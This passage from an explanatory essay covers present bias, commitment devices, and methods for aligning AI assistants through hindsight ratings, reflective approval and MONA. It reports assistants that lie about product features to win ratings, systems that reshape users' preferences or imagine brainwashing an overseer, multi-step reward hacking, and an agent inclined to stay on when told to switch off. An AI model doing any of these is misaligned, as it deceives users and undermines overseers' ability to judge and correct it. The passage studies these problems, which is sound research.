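Present bias costs this person about a dollar, while the deadline would cost them four because it might fall on their busiest day. With other plausible numbers, a free deadline is worth having, but if setting it up costs $5 in money and bother, it is rarely worthwhile, and a partly naive person sees even less reason to pay. This fits the popularity of the phone limits, which were free and took a few taps to set up. However, the model covers a single chore with a modest cost of delay, and Laibson leaves open how many other situations are like it.

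### Locks that fail

Even people who do commit often choose badly. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) studied 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines and offered half of them an account that required regular deposits. Of those offered the account, 27% opened one, and each client chose the penalty for missing deposits. By the date each person was saving for, the offer had raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, nearly three times the effect of an account that only restricted withdrawals.

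But 55% of the clients defaulted and paid their penalty, usually about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came straight after the account was opened, so most defaulters had saved almost nothing in return. John argues that many had set their penalties too low. Suppose the person facing the late-night chat believes their β is 0.72. They expect the chat to be worth +0.24 to them on the night, so they arrange a penalty of 0.3. But the chat turns out to be worth +0.4 that night, so they stay up, incur the penalty, and end with −2.3 instead of the −2 they would have had without it.

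John's data fit this explanation. People who showed more signs of sophistication were less likely to open the account, and those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Most clients either stopped right away or completed the whole plan. Random misfortunes would have stopped people at all stages, so bad luck, though a simpler explanation, fits the data less well.

Other commitment devices often have high failure rates too. Two-thirds of the smokers who signed contracts failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. Half of the locked savings accounts never received a second deposit. People who fail can still benefit, since several of the smokers reported spending less on cigarettes before they gave up trying to quit.

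Some people also sign up for commitment contracts for reasons that have little to do with self-control. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,248 participants that offered people contracts to go to the gym more often. Take-up was high and people exercised more, but the researchers found that careless valuations and mistaken beliefs had influenced who accepted. Take-up had little connection with how present-biased people were, or thought they were. Information that made people more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts, although the simple theory predicts the opposite. The researchers' model implies that offering the contracts left people worse off on balance, and that paying people for each visit would have been a better way to get the same extra exercise.

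Social pressure can have a similar effect, because people may accept a lock to please whoever is offering it. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the phone limits, because people kept them for 12 weeks and those who used them also showed other signs of wanting to cut down.

Requesting a commitment device is some evidence that a person expects to do something they would now rather prevent. It is better evidence if they came up with the idea themselves, gave something up for it, or renewed it after living with it. Not requesting one is much weaker evidence that they have no such problem, since they may not foresee it or may find the device too much trouble. Even a sincere, well-informed request shows only what someone wants when they make it. Whether that is also good for them depends on the standard of welfare. For example, a person who habitually plans too much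 work could use a commitment device to hold themselves to it.

### Sunday's instruction and Friday's order

Some personal AI agents can now spend their users' money. Suppose a user tells their assistant on Sunday to refuse any purchase after 11 p.m., then tells it at midnight on Friday to buy a jacket. Ordering the jacket is worth +10 to them that night, and being short of money later is worth −12. With a β of 0.7, they value the purchase at −1.4 on Sunday and +1.6 on Friday. Looking back, they will value it at −2.

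An assistant that maximises Friday's rating will buy the jacket despite the user's instruction on Sunday. That instruction affects its choice only if ignoring it would annoy the user on Friday, and a user who has just overruled the instruction won't be annoyed. If the assistant also tries to maximise ratings on later Fridays, it has a reason to talk the user out of making such rules.

An assistant that maximises Sunday's rating refuses the purchase. But Sunday's user rated a rule, and may not have thought about every purchase it covers. Suppose that on Friday night their father goes into hospital and they need a train ticket. An assistant that follows the rule literally refuses to buy it, while one that predicts what Sunday's user would have thought of this purchase buys it, as long as it can tell a real emergency from an invented one. If the user gets a pay rise on Wednesday, or decides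 that the rule was silly, both assistants keep acting on Sunday's rating even though the user no longer agrees with it.

Three additions to the rule would let some of Friday's reasons through.

With a *cooling-off delay*, the assistant accepts the order on Friday but acts on it the next morning. If it then buys without asking again, all the effects of the order are still in the future when the user gives it, so even at midnight the jacket is worth −1.4 to them and they don't order it. If the assistant asks again in the morning, the pleasure of ordering is immediate again, and a purely present-biased user says yes. Asking again helps only if the urge came from something temporary, such as being tired or having been drinking. There is little direct evidence on how long a delay should be. Allcott and colleagues let most people extend a phone limit after a randomly assigned wait of 0, 2, 5 or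 20 minutes, but left the comparison between waits for a separate paper.

With a *costly override*, the user can buy at once by paying a fee, perhaps to charity. Any fee above 1.6 deters the user from buying the jacket, but a purchase with a much larger benefit would still be worth the fee. The danger, which John describes, is that a user who underestimates Friday's temptation may set the fee too low, say at 1.2, and end up both buying the jacket and paying the fee.

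A *trusted third party*, such as the user's sister, can approve exceptions. She doesn't feel the temptation, and she probably knows whether their father is in hospital. But she has to be awake, the user loses some privacy, and she may approve or refuse a jacket based on her own taste instead of the user's interests.

| | The jacket | The train ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise Friday's rating | Buys | Buys |
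| Follow Sunday's words | Refuses | Refuses |
| Predict Sunday's view of this purchase | Refuses | Buys, if it believes the user |
| Wait until morning | Depends on whether it asks again | Buys too late |
| Charge a fee of 2 | User decides against it | Buys, and the user pays 2 |
| Ask the sister | Probably refuses | Buys, if she answers |

A fee with a short delay looks like a reasonable default for spending, because neither requires the assistant to judge the user's motives. Which one the user chooses matters much less for purchases they can return.

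### Whether the earlier instruction has authority

The user may face no emergency, have learned nothing new since Sunday, and simply want the jacket. Philosophers disagree about whether Sunday's resolution then gives the user any reason to go without it.

Michael Bratman argued in 1998 that it can be rational for a person to stick to a plan if they would later be glad they did and would regret giving in. The user will regret the jacket, so Bratman's argument supports sticking to the plan. Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), emphasised not reopening the question. He thinks of a resolution as an intention people form to withstand desires they expect to have. Temptation tends to change their judgement of what is best as well as what they want, so a person who reconsiders while tempted will probably reach the tempting answer. On Holton's view, an assistant helps the user by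 declining to discuss the jacket at midnight.

Other philosophers have argued that keeping resolutions benefits people by their own standards. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone on a coffee break who wants to watch one episode of a series, but knows they will then want another and could lose the afternoon's work. If they can't trust themselves to stop, they would do better to watch none, even though they prefer one episode to none before, during and after the break. David Gauthier concluded that it is rational to act on a policy of keeping such resolutions because a person does better with that policy. Edward McClennen compared it to cooperation, in which the earlier and later selves both gain if each does its part.

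The paper rejects both arguments. After the first episode, the best policy seems, to the viewer, to be keeping every resolution except this one. The comparison with cooperation also fails, because the later self is either a separate party that never agreed to the bargain or the same person, who has changed their mind. People also don't have to care now about what they used to want or will want later, which is a problem for Bratman's appeal to regret as well.

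On this view, what matters is which preference better reflects what the person fundamentally cares about. The user has reason to resist the midnight preference if it is a distortion, whether or not they made a resolution, but a resolution seldom gives them reason to resist it otherwise. The later preference can be the truer one. In an example from Chrisoula Andreou, a woman makes a well-informed decision to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. A doctor who held her to the earlier decision would make a serious mistake.

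Williamson (2024), in *Managing Temptation*, gives plans more weight. He describes planning to write a paper but preferring, each day, to play a video game for one more day. His preferences don't change between the planning and the playing, and he never prefers a month of the game and no paper, yet following his preferences day by day leads to that outcome. He argues that people should carry out a plan when they reach the situation it was made for with the same preferences and beliefs. The urge to keep playing is then a force they don't identify with.

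This covers a user who orders something small every Friday and dislikes the total. It helps less with a single jacket, because there the preference itself has changed. But Williamson discusses a rule from Andreou that would be useful to an assistant. A person may depart from a plan for some reason only if they could act on that kind of reason every time and still get an acceptable result. "I want it tonight" would apply every Friday, but "My father is in hospital" would not. The assistant can use this test without deciding which of the user's selves is the real one, although some users will learn to make up reasons that pass it.

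### Locks that somebody else chooses

A company could also block late-night purchases for all its users. That would protect naive people, who would never ask for a block. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, describes a gentler way for naive people to come under restrictions. They may join an organisation because its members have done well, without realising that its rules are the reason.

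When users choose a lock themselves, they specify which purchases they expect to regret, at what hours, and with what exceptions. A company imposing a lock would have to guess, and people differ a great deal. A nurse who works nights, for example, may do all her sensible shopping at 2 a.m. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day to social media use for 22% of their participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A limit that suited the second group would mostly be a nuisance to the first.

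The user should also be able to remove a lock they chose. With the phone limits, changes took effect the next day. If the jacket rule worked the same way, a user who cancelled it on Friday would still be bound by it that night but free of it on Saturday. An assistant could ask new users whether they want such a rule, which would reach some naive people. Because many people accept commitments by mistake, it would be safer to attach no penalty unless the user asks for one.

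### Steering by refusal

Users who give no instructions can still try to teach a system through what they accept and refuse. Shirali's model, the one with the therapy chatbot, represents this as a game in which the user moves first by settling on a pattern of accepting and refusing. The algorithm, which can't at first distinguish one type of user from another, then responds with whatever it predicts will keep the user engaged longest.

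In another of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while they work but also loves a particular singer, whose songs distract them. Suppose the singer holds their attention for 20 minutes at a time and calm music for 10. They must then refuse the singer's songs more than half the time before calm music becomes the better choice for the algorithm, and each time they refuse, they miss a song they would have enjoyed.

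Whether this is worth it depends on how far ahead they look. Suppose giving in brings r_a at every interaction, while refusing brings nothing now and the larger benefit r_b every time after that. If the user discounts by γ per interaction, refusing is better when

γr_b / (1 − γ) > r_a / (1 − γ), which means γ > r_a / r_b

Shirali measures foresight as 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of interactions a user takes into account. With this measure, the condition becomes the familiar threshold, r_b/(r_b − r_a). The threshold disappears if enough other users want the same thing. The algorithm then offers calm music from the start, and a user loses nothing by being willing to refuse the singer.

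Shirali's users discount steadily, and present bias makes steering much harder. A naive user with a β of 0.7 compares refusing now with giving in once more and refusing next time. Refusing now wins only if

βγr_b > r_a

With r_b at 3 and r_a at 2, the user has to look more than 21 interactions ahead instead of three. With r_a at 2.7, no amount of foresight is enough, because 0.7 × 3 is 2.1, which is less than 2.7. At every interaction, this user sincerely intends to start refusing next time, but the algorithm's data show only that the user always accepts.

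Users who teach a system by refusing what it offers need self-control just when they are short of it. If they give it an instruction on Sunday instead, they don't have to turn down a song or a jacket to do so, and they need to foresee only that Friday will be difficult.

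## Ratings given after the consequences

A developer can ask people to rate an assistant's advice after they learn what it led to. These hindsight ratings are called real if the raters have lived with the consequences, and simulated if they have only seen a prediction of them. Hindsight ratings work well at correcting errors caused by false beliefs. It is less certain how well they correct for present bias, and they give an AI system an incentive to change the person who will do the rating.

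### Simulating the outcome first

Someone who rates shopping advice as the chat ends has to guess how the purchase will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, replaced the guess with a simulated outcome. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has five steps:

1. A user asks an assistant for advice and gets a reply.
2. The user decides what to do, such as which television to buy.
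3. A world model, which predicts the results of actions, simulates what follows. It might report that the television lacks the resolution the user needed.
4. The rater sees this outcome and only then rates the advice.
5. Training makes highly rated replies more likely, as in ordinary RLHF.

The two kinds of rating estimate different quantities:

Foresight value = expected utility, using the *user's* beliefs after the chat

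Hindsight value = expected utility, using the *world model's* beliefs

Suppose a television with the right resolution is worth +1 to a user, one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The only television available doesn't have that resolution. If the assistant claims that it does, and the user becomes 95% sure, the user expects buying it to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.9. If the assistant answers honestly, the user buys nothing and gets 0. Immediate ratings therefore favor the lie over the honest answer.

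The lie leads to a purchase, which scores −1 with hindsight. Even if the world model is wrong about the resolution 20% of the time, the lie scores −0.6 on average and honesty still scores higher. Sounding more confident doesn't help the assistant, because the world model isn't given the conversation. The assistant's words can affect the predicted outcome only through what the user does.

### Televisions with hidden features

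Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger Llama model played the users, gave the ratings and simulated the outcomes. The assistant could see every product's features, while the user had to ask about them.

The team scored each outcome by its "true utility", which is 0 if the user buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the user's requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one example, a user needs a television with 8K resolution, and the two suitable sets cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the other scores 0.77. The assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely said that a third set, at $1,010, also had 8K resolution, and the user bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

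The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, the older of the two models they trained.

| Training | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, users were almost perfectly satisfied but would have done better to buy nothing. The weaker simulator worked nearly as well as the stronger one, which fits the argument that its errors don't reward the assistant for lying. Hindsight training also made the newer model, Llama-3-8B, more truthful outside the shopping task, raising its average score on a set of tests for made-up information from 0.44 to 0.50. When the model was trained on immediate ratings instead, the score fell to 0.43.

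Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

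| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, and the one that served people worse scored slightly higher.

Hidden product features caused the gap. People approved of the first chatbot because they believed what it told them, and their ratings fell when they learned the truth. The study therefore shows that collecting ratings after the consequences can correct for false beliefs. It doesn't test present bias, because the shoppers had no immediate pleasure to weigh against a later harm they knew about.

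Simulated hindsight might not help a present-biased user. Someone with a β of 0.7 who is enjoying a late-night chat already knows that they will be tired tomorrow. If a simulation shows them yawning at their desk, the tiredness is still in the future, and they still approve of the chat. A vivid simulation might make them care more, but the study gives no evidence either way. A rater who isn't having the chat could weigh tonight and tomorrow equally and give it −2, so any benefit from simulation here may come from having somebody else do the rating.

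### Asking again two days later

Ratings given after real consequences take longer to collect. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then to rate it again when they may have acted on it. The second prompt appears after BITE detects an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. For example, a hotel booking confirmation could trigger a second rating of travel advice. The email doesn't prove that the person followed the advice or that it had any consequences.

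Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations.

Trust ratings changed in 40 of the follow-ups and fell in 32 of those. Relevance ratings changed more often, falling 36 times and rising 18 times. Accuracy ratings fell in 20 of the 23 cases where they changed. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five scales, and only the result for trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). If the scales were unrelated, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

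The interviews explain the changes in ratings better than the averages do. One participant relied on ChatGPT to tell colleagues confidently about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another checked a school project against published papers and raised their ratings for accuracy and relevance. Both had learned something new about the answer, so their first ratings reflected missing information rather than a downside they had foreseen but given too little weight.

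BITE may also have caused some of the decline. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more aware of the chatbot's affirming manner and more critical of its feedback. Gebreegziabher and colleagues add that they can't separate better judgement from hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was predictable.

### When the pleasure is over

Someone who rates a late night the next morning is tired and no longer having fun. They may give too little weight to the fun they had, just as they gave too little weight the night before to how tired they would be.

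Suppose an evening with an old friend is worth +8 at the time and −5 the next day, or (8, −5) for short. Its considered value on the long-run view is 3. If the person counts past pleasure at half its worth, they rate it

½ × 8 − 5 = −1

An assistant trained on such ratings would advise against the evening. The figure of one half is only an illustration, but there is reason to expect some error of this kind in remembered utility, because people's memories of an episode largely ignore how long it lasted.

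The table compares this rater with one who has a β of 0.7 and rates each option at the time. It uses the evening out and three options from earlier sections.

| Option | Considered value | Rating at the time | Rating the next day | Average of the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening with a friend (8, −5) | 3 | 4.5 | −1 | 1.75 |
| Late-night chat (6, −8) | −2 | 0.4 | −5 | −2.3 |
| Tutoring (−1, +4) | 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.65 |
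| Stronger flattery (8, −8) | 0 | 2.4 | −4 | −0.8 |

At the time, the person approves of the late-night chat, though it is bad for them, and the next day they disapprove of the evening out, though it is good for them. Averaging each event's two ratings gets both events right because the errors partly cancel. But if the first rating covers only the conversation, the chat's average is wrongly positive, at +0.5.

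Waiting a week, until the tiredness has also passed, may work better. A rater who then halves both effects values the evening at 1.5 and ranks all four options correctly.

### Luck and loyalty

Good advice sometimes turns out badly. Suppose an assistant recommends a $40 travel insurance policy to people who each have a 5% chance of losing $2,000. Buying it leaves them $60 better off on average, but about 95 of every 100 buyers have no trouble on their trip and end up $40 poorer.

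Suppose 100 people follow advice that leaves five of them much better off and 95 slightly worse off, for a net gain overall. If they judge the advice by how things turned out for them, which psychologists call outcome bias, it gets 95 thumbs down and five thumbs up. Ratings in proportion to each person's gain or loss would average out correctly, because the five large gains outweigh the 95 small losses, but thumbs don't record the size of either. A simulation has an advantage here because it can show a rater the whole spread of outcomes instead of the single one that happened.

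*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected one less, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. People also tend to persist with a failing plan once they have invested in it.

Such rationalisation raises hindsight ratings for whatever the user ended up doing. Someone torn between two similar flats may be pleased a month later with whichever one the assistant recommended, so their rating is weak evidence of whether it chose well. An assistant that pushes undecided people towards a decision could get good ratings for nearly all its recommendations.

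### Waiting, paying and hearing nothing

The right delay depends on the advice. Two days may be enough to find out whether some code runs, but not whether a career change was wise. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much a short wait can miss. When raters look N steps ahead and the value of each step can vary by r, the error in comparing two courses of action is at most

γ^(N+1) × r / (1 − γ)

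where γ is the discount factor per step. With daily steps, r = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 73 points after 30 days and 2.5 after a year. A month of hindsight can therefore miss most of what matters if advice has lasting effects, although many purchases will reveal their faults much sooner.

A large developer could afford to collect ratings given after the consequences. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid each participant between $40 and $100, or $4.50 to $11 for each conversation rated twice. At that rate, 10,000 conversations, roughly the number of training examples Liang and colleagues generated for each task, would cost between $45,000 and $113,000. Getting users to share what they did after a conversation may be harder. Three of the eight BITE participants wanted finer control over which browsing data they shared.

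Missing replies are a more serious problem. BITE had no second rating for 111 of its 182 conversations. Suppose 100 people follow an assistant's advice, which helps 60 and harms 40. If half of those it harmed stop using the service and everyone else responds, 75% of the replies are favourable, even though the advice helped only 60% of the people who followed it.

Raters also rarely learn what would have happened if the assistant had said something else. In one case that Liang and colleagues found, a user wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but the assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one was suitable, and the user bought it. The simulation revealed only whether the purchased product met the requirement, so the user had no reason to complain. Full hindsight about every option would expose the false claim.

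A developer can avoid some of these problems by measuring results directly. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that an AI system can game an approval rating by pleasing the rater, whereas an outcome "cannot be flattered". That is a good reason to check whether the dishwasher has the right racks or the student passed the exam. But people still have to decide which outcomes matter, and an assistant can influence what they care about.

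### Changing the person who judges

Liang and colleagues argue that an assistant gains nothing by distorting expectations, but they assume the user's preferences stay fixed. Their argument therefore applies to an assistant that makes people believe a television has 8K resolution, but not to one that persuades them that resolution is unimportant.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models AI systems whose actions can change a person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things. The same person can therefore rate an action differently before and after it.

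In the simplest example given by Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each further showing at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, it gains from influencing him once it can make at least three showings. If Bob instead looks back and rates at the end, one showing is enough, because by then he is a conspiracy theorist and approves of it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that final ratings give a system "carte blanche" to influence people.

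In another of their examples, one closer to everyday life, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Eventually she eats what she likes and is sincerely content. She would rate the assistant highly a year later, although the Alice who made the request would be horrified.

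Immediate ratings are also open to influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that labellers compare replies after reading them, so they can prefer a reply because it flatters them or hides information. Waiting longer to collect ratings gives a system more time to change someone and to benefit from the change. But it can also expose harm, as when clickbait attracts users at first and then makes them distrust the recommendations. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

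Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count.

| The system serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's evaluation at each moment | It gains by making people easier to please |
| Their final evaluation | It can ignore everything they wanted before |
| Their initial evaluation | It can hold them to preferences they would have outgrown |
| The evaluations they would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping them improve their preferences |
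| Their evaluation at each moment, without altering how their preferences develop | It may be able to do very little |
| Their evaluation of the next step only | It can still use clickbait, and is less capable |
| One evaluation chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All of their possible evaluations, compared with doing nothing | Often it can only do nothing |

A system that serves a person's initial evaluation and ignores later changes to it has no reason to cause those changes for a better rating, but it can still serve the person badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would talk him into poetry and keep encouraging him, however miserable he was.

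The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy passes only if no version of the person would prefer the AI to do nothing, and the system then picks one that no other passing policy improves on for every version. This protects Bob and Alice, but it also lets any biased version of the person veto a policy. The person values the evening with a friend at 2.1 when planning it a day ahead and 4.5 on the night, but rates it at −1 when tired the next morning. If doing nothing scores 0, an assistant following the rule couldn't suggest the evening.

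### How much do chatbots change people's values?

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults advised people facing real dilemmas. For one dilemma, some participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed text written by AI. The chatbots were instructed not to recommend anything or promote any values.

The conversations still shifted people's answers on a values questionnaire towards personal interests, such as achievement, and away from concern for others and for tradition. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, and had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which people considered without AI.

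The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people each discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One chatbot argued from moral rules and the other from consequences. Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in leaning towards rules and 0.98 in leaning towards consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. People answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered particular arguments without changing their principles.

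A rating collected two days later would probably avoid the temporary influence that Rahman and colleagues found, but not the more lasting kind. Neither experiment trained a chatbot to earn good hindsight ratings, so while they show that people's values can change, they don't show that such training would teach a system to change them. The closest evidence is the advice setting in Williams and colleagues' experiment, where the model earned better ratings by changing its simulated users' moods, not their values.

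### Allowing some influence

People often want an assistant to change them, as when a student hopes to become more interested in a subject or a therapy patient hopes to worry less. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes learning more about what one wants from a genuine change of values. Learning makes the new preference better informed than the old one, but after a genuine change neither is better informed, so a hindsight rating has no special authority.

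Kanwal and Tran accept that influence is unavoidable and propose to limit it. They object that Carroll and colleagues' unanimity rule would often recommend inaction. Their alternative asks whether the person's final preferences endorse what happened, but only after ruling out systems that change the person too much. They compare the person's preferences at each time t with what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor:

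Total influence = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + …

Here Δₜ is the distance between the two sets of preferences at time t. The total must stay below a fixed budget, and no single Δₜ may be too large. The system also must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. An assistant that gradually talked Alice out of her health worries would use up its budget, and would break the rule about beliefs if her worries were justified.

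The sum counts a lasting change again in every period, so even a helpful change can use up the budget. If an assistant helps someone lose the desire to smoke, and the difference from the baseline is 0.1 a day, the change uses up a budget of 3 in a month, just as a harmful change of the same size would. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where the person's existing preferences reflect addiction. They leave open the choice of baseline, the size of the budget and how to measure preferences.

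Two other proposals concern how a system should respond once someone's values have changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that tying an assistant to a user's present values could stop the user from growing, and suggests quickly updating the assistant's model of those values. That would suit someone who changed their mind after having a child, but it would be dangerous for Alice because the assistant would adopt the preferences it had created. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues instead that a developer needs to know why a preference changed, and should adapt to legitimate changes but not to random variation.

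A developer could at least find out how much an assistant changes people by randomly choosing which users get it, then comparing the two groups' values over several months. This wouldn't show whether the changes are welcome, but users can partly answer that before the influence begins. For instance, Alice could say at the start that the assistant may suggest tastier vegetables but must not try to make her worry less about her health.

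## Approval on reflection and agents that plan one step ahead

If a person judges advice only after seeing its consequences, the assistant has time to change that person before they judge it. A developer can instead ask for the judgement early and try to improve it. The assistant could act on the rating its user would give after long thought, on an overseer's forecast of where each step leads, on aims the user has stated, or on written principles about users' wellbeing.

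The same three questions apply to each design: whether it corrects present bias, whether the assistant can still gain by influencing whoever rates it, and whether the user stays in charge.

### A few hours at a desk

Christiano's imaginary agent, Arthur, predicts how his overseer, Hugh, would rate an action after a few hours' thought. In the Arbital essay that describes Arthur, Christiano explains that a much longer period, such as centuries of study, might change Hugh's priorities. Hugh might come to care less about the real world, or decide that he was living in a simulation. After a few hours, he would still be close to his ordinary self, and his rating would be easier to predict. Christiano also suggests specifying the setting, with the rater "sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions".

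A follow-up on Arbital, *Abstract approval-direction*, adds that rating an action takes much less wisdom than rating a whole future. An agent might have to pick one of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To rate the choice, Hugh only has to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond, using the agent's evidence and at least as much thinking time as the agent has. People can do that much reflection in practice, so a developer could collect real examples to train on.

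More thinking time doesn't necessarily correct present bias, though. Suppose the imagined rater has a β of 0.7 and is facing the late-night chat at midnight. They already know how tired they will be, so after three hours of thought they may still value the chat at +0.4. The same person values it at −1.4 when sitting at a desk the previous afternoon. Here the correction comes from the change of setting, which a developer leaves out by specifying only the number of hours.

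### Learning from ratings that hardly anyone gives

Very few people think for three hours about a chatbot's reply. Collecting 10,000 ratings takes 11 hours at four seconds each, about the pace of the 2017 experiments, but 30,000 hours, or roughly 15 years of full-time work, at three hours each. A developer will therefore have many quick ratings and few reflective ones, and a model trained on both will mostly learn to predict the quick ones.

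Christiano doubted that prediction would be a serious problem. He wrote that even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get him candy. That is probably true of Hugh's quick approval, but it isn't very reassuring, because a system that learned it from quick ratings would need separate evidence that Hugh, on reflection, would rather eat less candy.

It would take less work to collect both kinds of rating for a small set of replies and train a model to predict the difference. The model might learn that flattering replies usually lose several points on reflection. But with so few examples, it would misjudge some unusual replies, and optimisation would favour the ones it overrated.

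Christiano preferred that people reflect with help from existing AI systems, for perhaps a week. He left open whether this would inform them well enough to judge what the systems were doing. He also saw a danger in showing people the actions at all, because merely looking at an action optimised for approval may distort their judgement. Some researchers consider that a fatal objection.

Approval on reflection also requires a definition of reflection. Christiano calls it a tricky philosophical problem to infer from a person's behavior what they would think if they made no mistakes, and he would rather specify an explicit procedure. But different procedures can give different answers. The person who always wants one more year of life will adopt the view of whichever philosopher they meet first, so even if a procedure includes both philosophers, the answer depends on their order.

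### Whether the agent looks for mistakes

Christiano hoped to keep an agent from searching for Hugh's mistakes by using approval to choose the agent's calculations as well as its actions. Before Arthur runs a calculation, he predicts whether Hugh would approve of it. Hugh would reject a search for proposals that he is likely to misunderstand and overrate, so Arthur never runs one. Arthur might still come across such a proposal by accident.

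Arthur can't check every step this way, because checking whether Hugh approves is itself a calculation. Christiano accepts that the smallest steps will follow simple rules that somebody chose because they tend to produce results Hugh approves of.

He also conceded that the idea doesn't suit every way of building AI. If developers search through many candidate systems and keep those that behave best, they have very little control over how those systems reason. A system that earned high approval in every test might not keep seeking approval outside the tests. Reinforcement learning on ratings looks more like this kind of search than like Arthur.

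Even a real Arthur would have no special protection against present bias. He could think about what Hugh would enjoy tonight without looking for Hugh's errors, and Hugh might approve of that reasoning if he is enjoying himself.

The design does better against manipulation, as Steven Byrnes explains in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, following an analysis by Demski. An agent that maximises the approval it will receive has a reason to brainwash Hugh, because the brainwashed Hugh will approve. If the agent instead rates plans by how Hugh would judge them as he is now, brainwashing gets a low rating. Byrnes thinks people sometimes work like this. Suppose Alex admires someone who prizes honesty, and could win that person's praise by pretending to be honest. He drops the plan because he can imagine how appalled they would be by it.

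In an AI system, a learned model would have to stand in for the person, since nobody could inspect billions of plans. Byrnes doesn't know how to handle disagreements between the model and the person. A commenter on his post added that if the imagined approval drifts from what is good, there is no feedback to correct it.

It is less obvious that Hugh stays in charge. If he wants to go on chatting, and Arthur predicts that he would disapprove after a few hours' thought at his desk, Arthur might refuse. Hugh could protest, but Arthur would still follow the predicted judgment. Part of the answer is that the imagined Hugh rates Arthur's conduct as well as the late night. People can think late nights are bad for them and still want, on reflection, an assistant that does what they ask. Christiano makes a similar point about an agent that is told to switch off but predicts it could be more useful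 by staying on. The agent switches off if its user would, on reflection, reward it for doing so.

An assistant that mentioned the time once and then kept talking might get the best reflective rating. Christiano also recommends that Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants.

### Planning one step at a time

The method in *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, puts part of this idea into practice. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the current step to maximise

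r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for this step, r₂ is the reward for the next, and γ discounts later steps. MONA chooses it to maximise

r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's forward-looking approval. Under the first rule, an agent can learn to take a step that earns nothing because it makes a later reward easier to get. Under the second, the agent learns to take such a step only if the overseer can see the point of it.

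Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to stop multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in an unwanted way by taking two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. They tested it in three settings.

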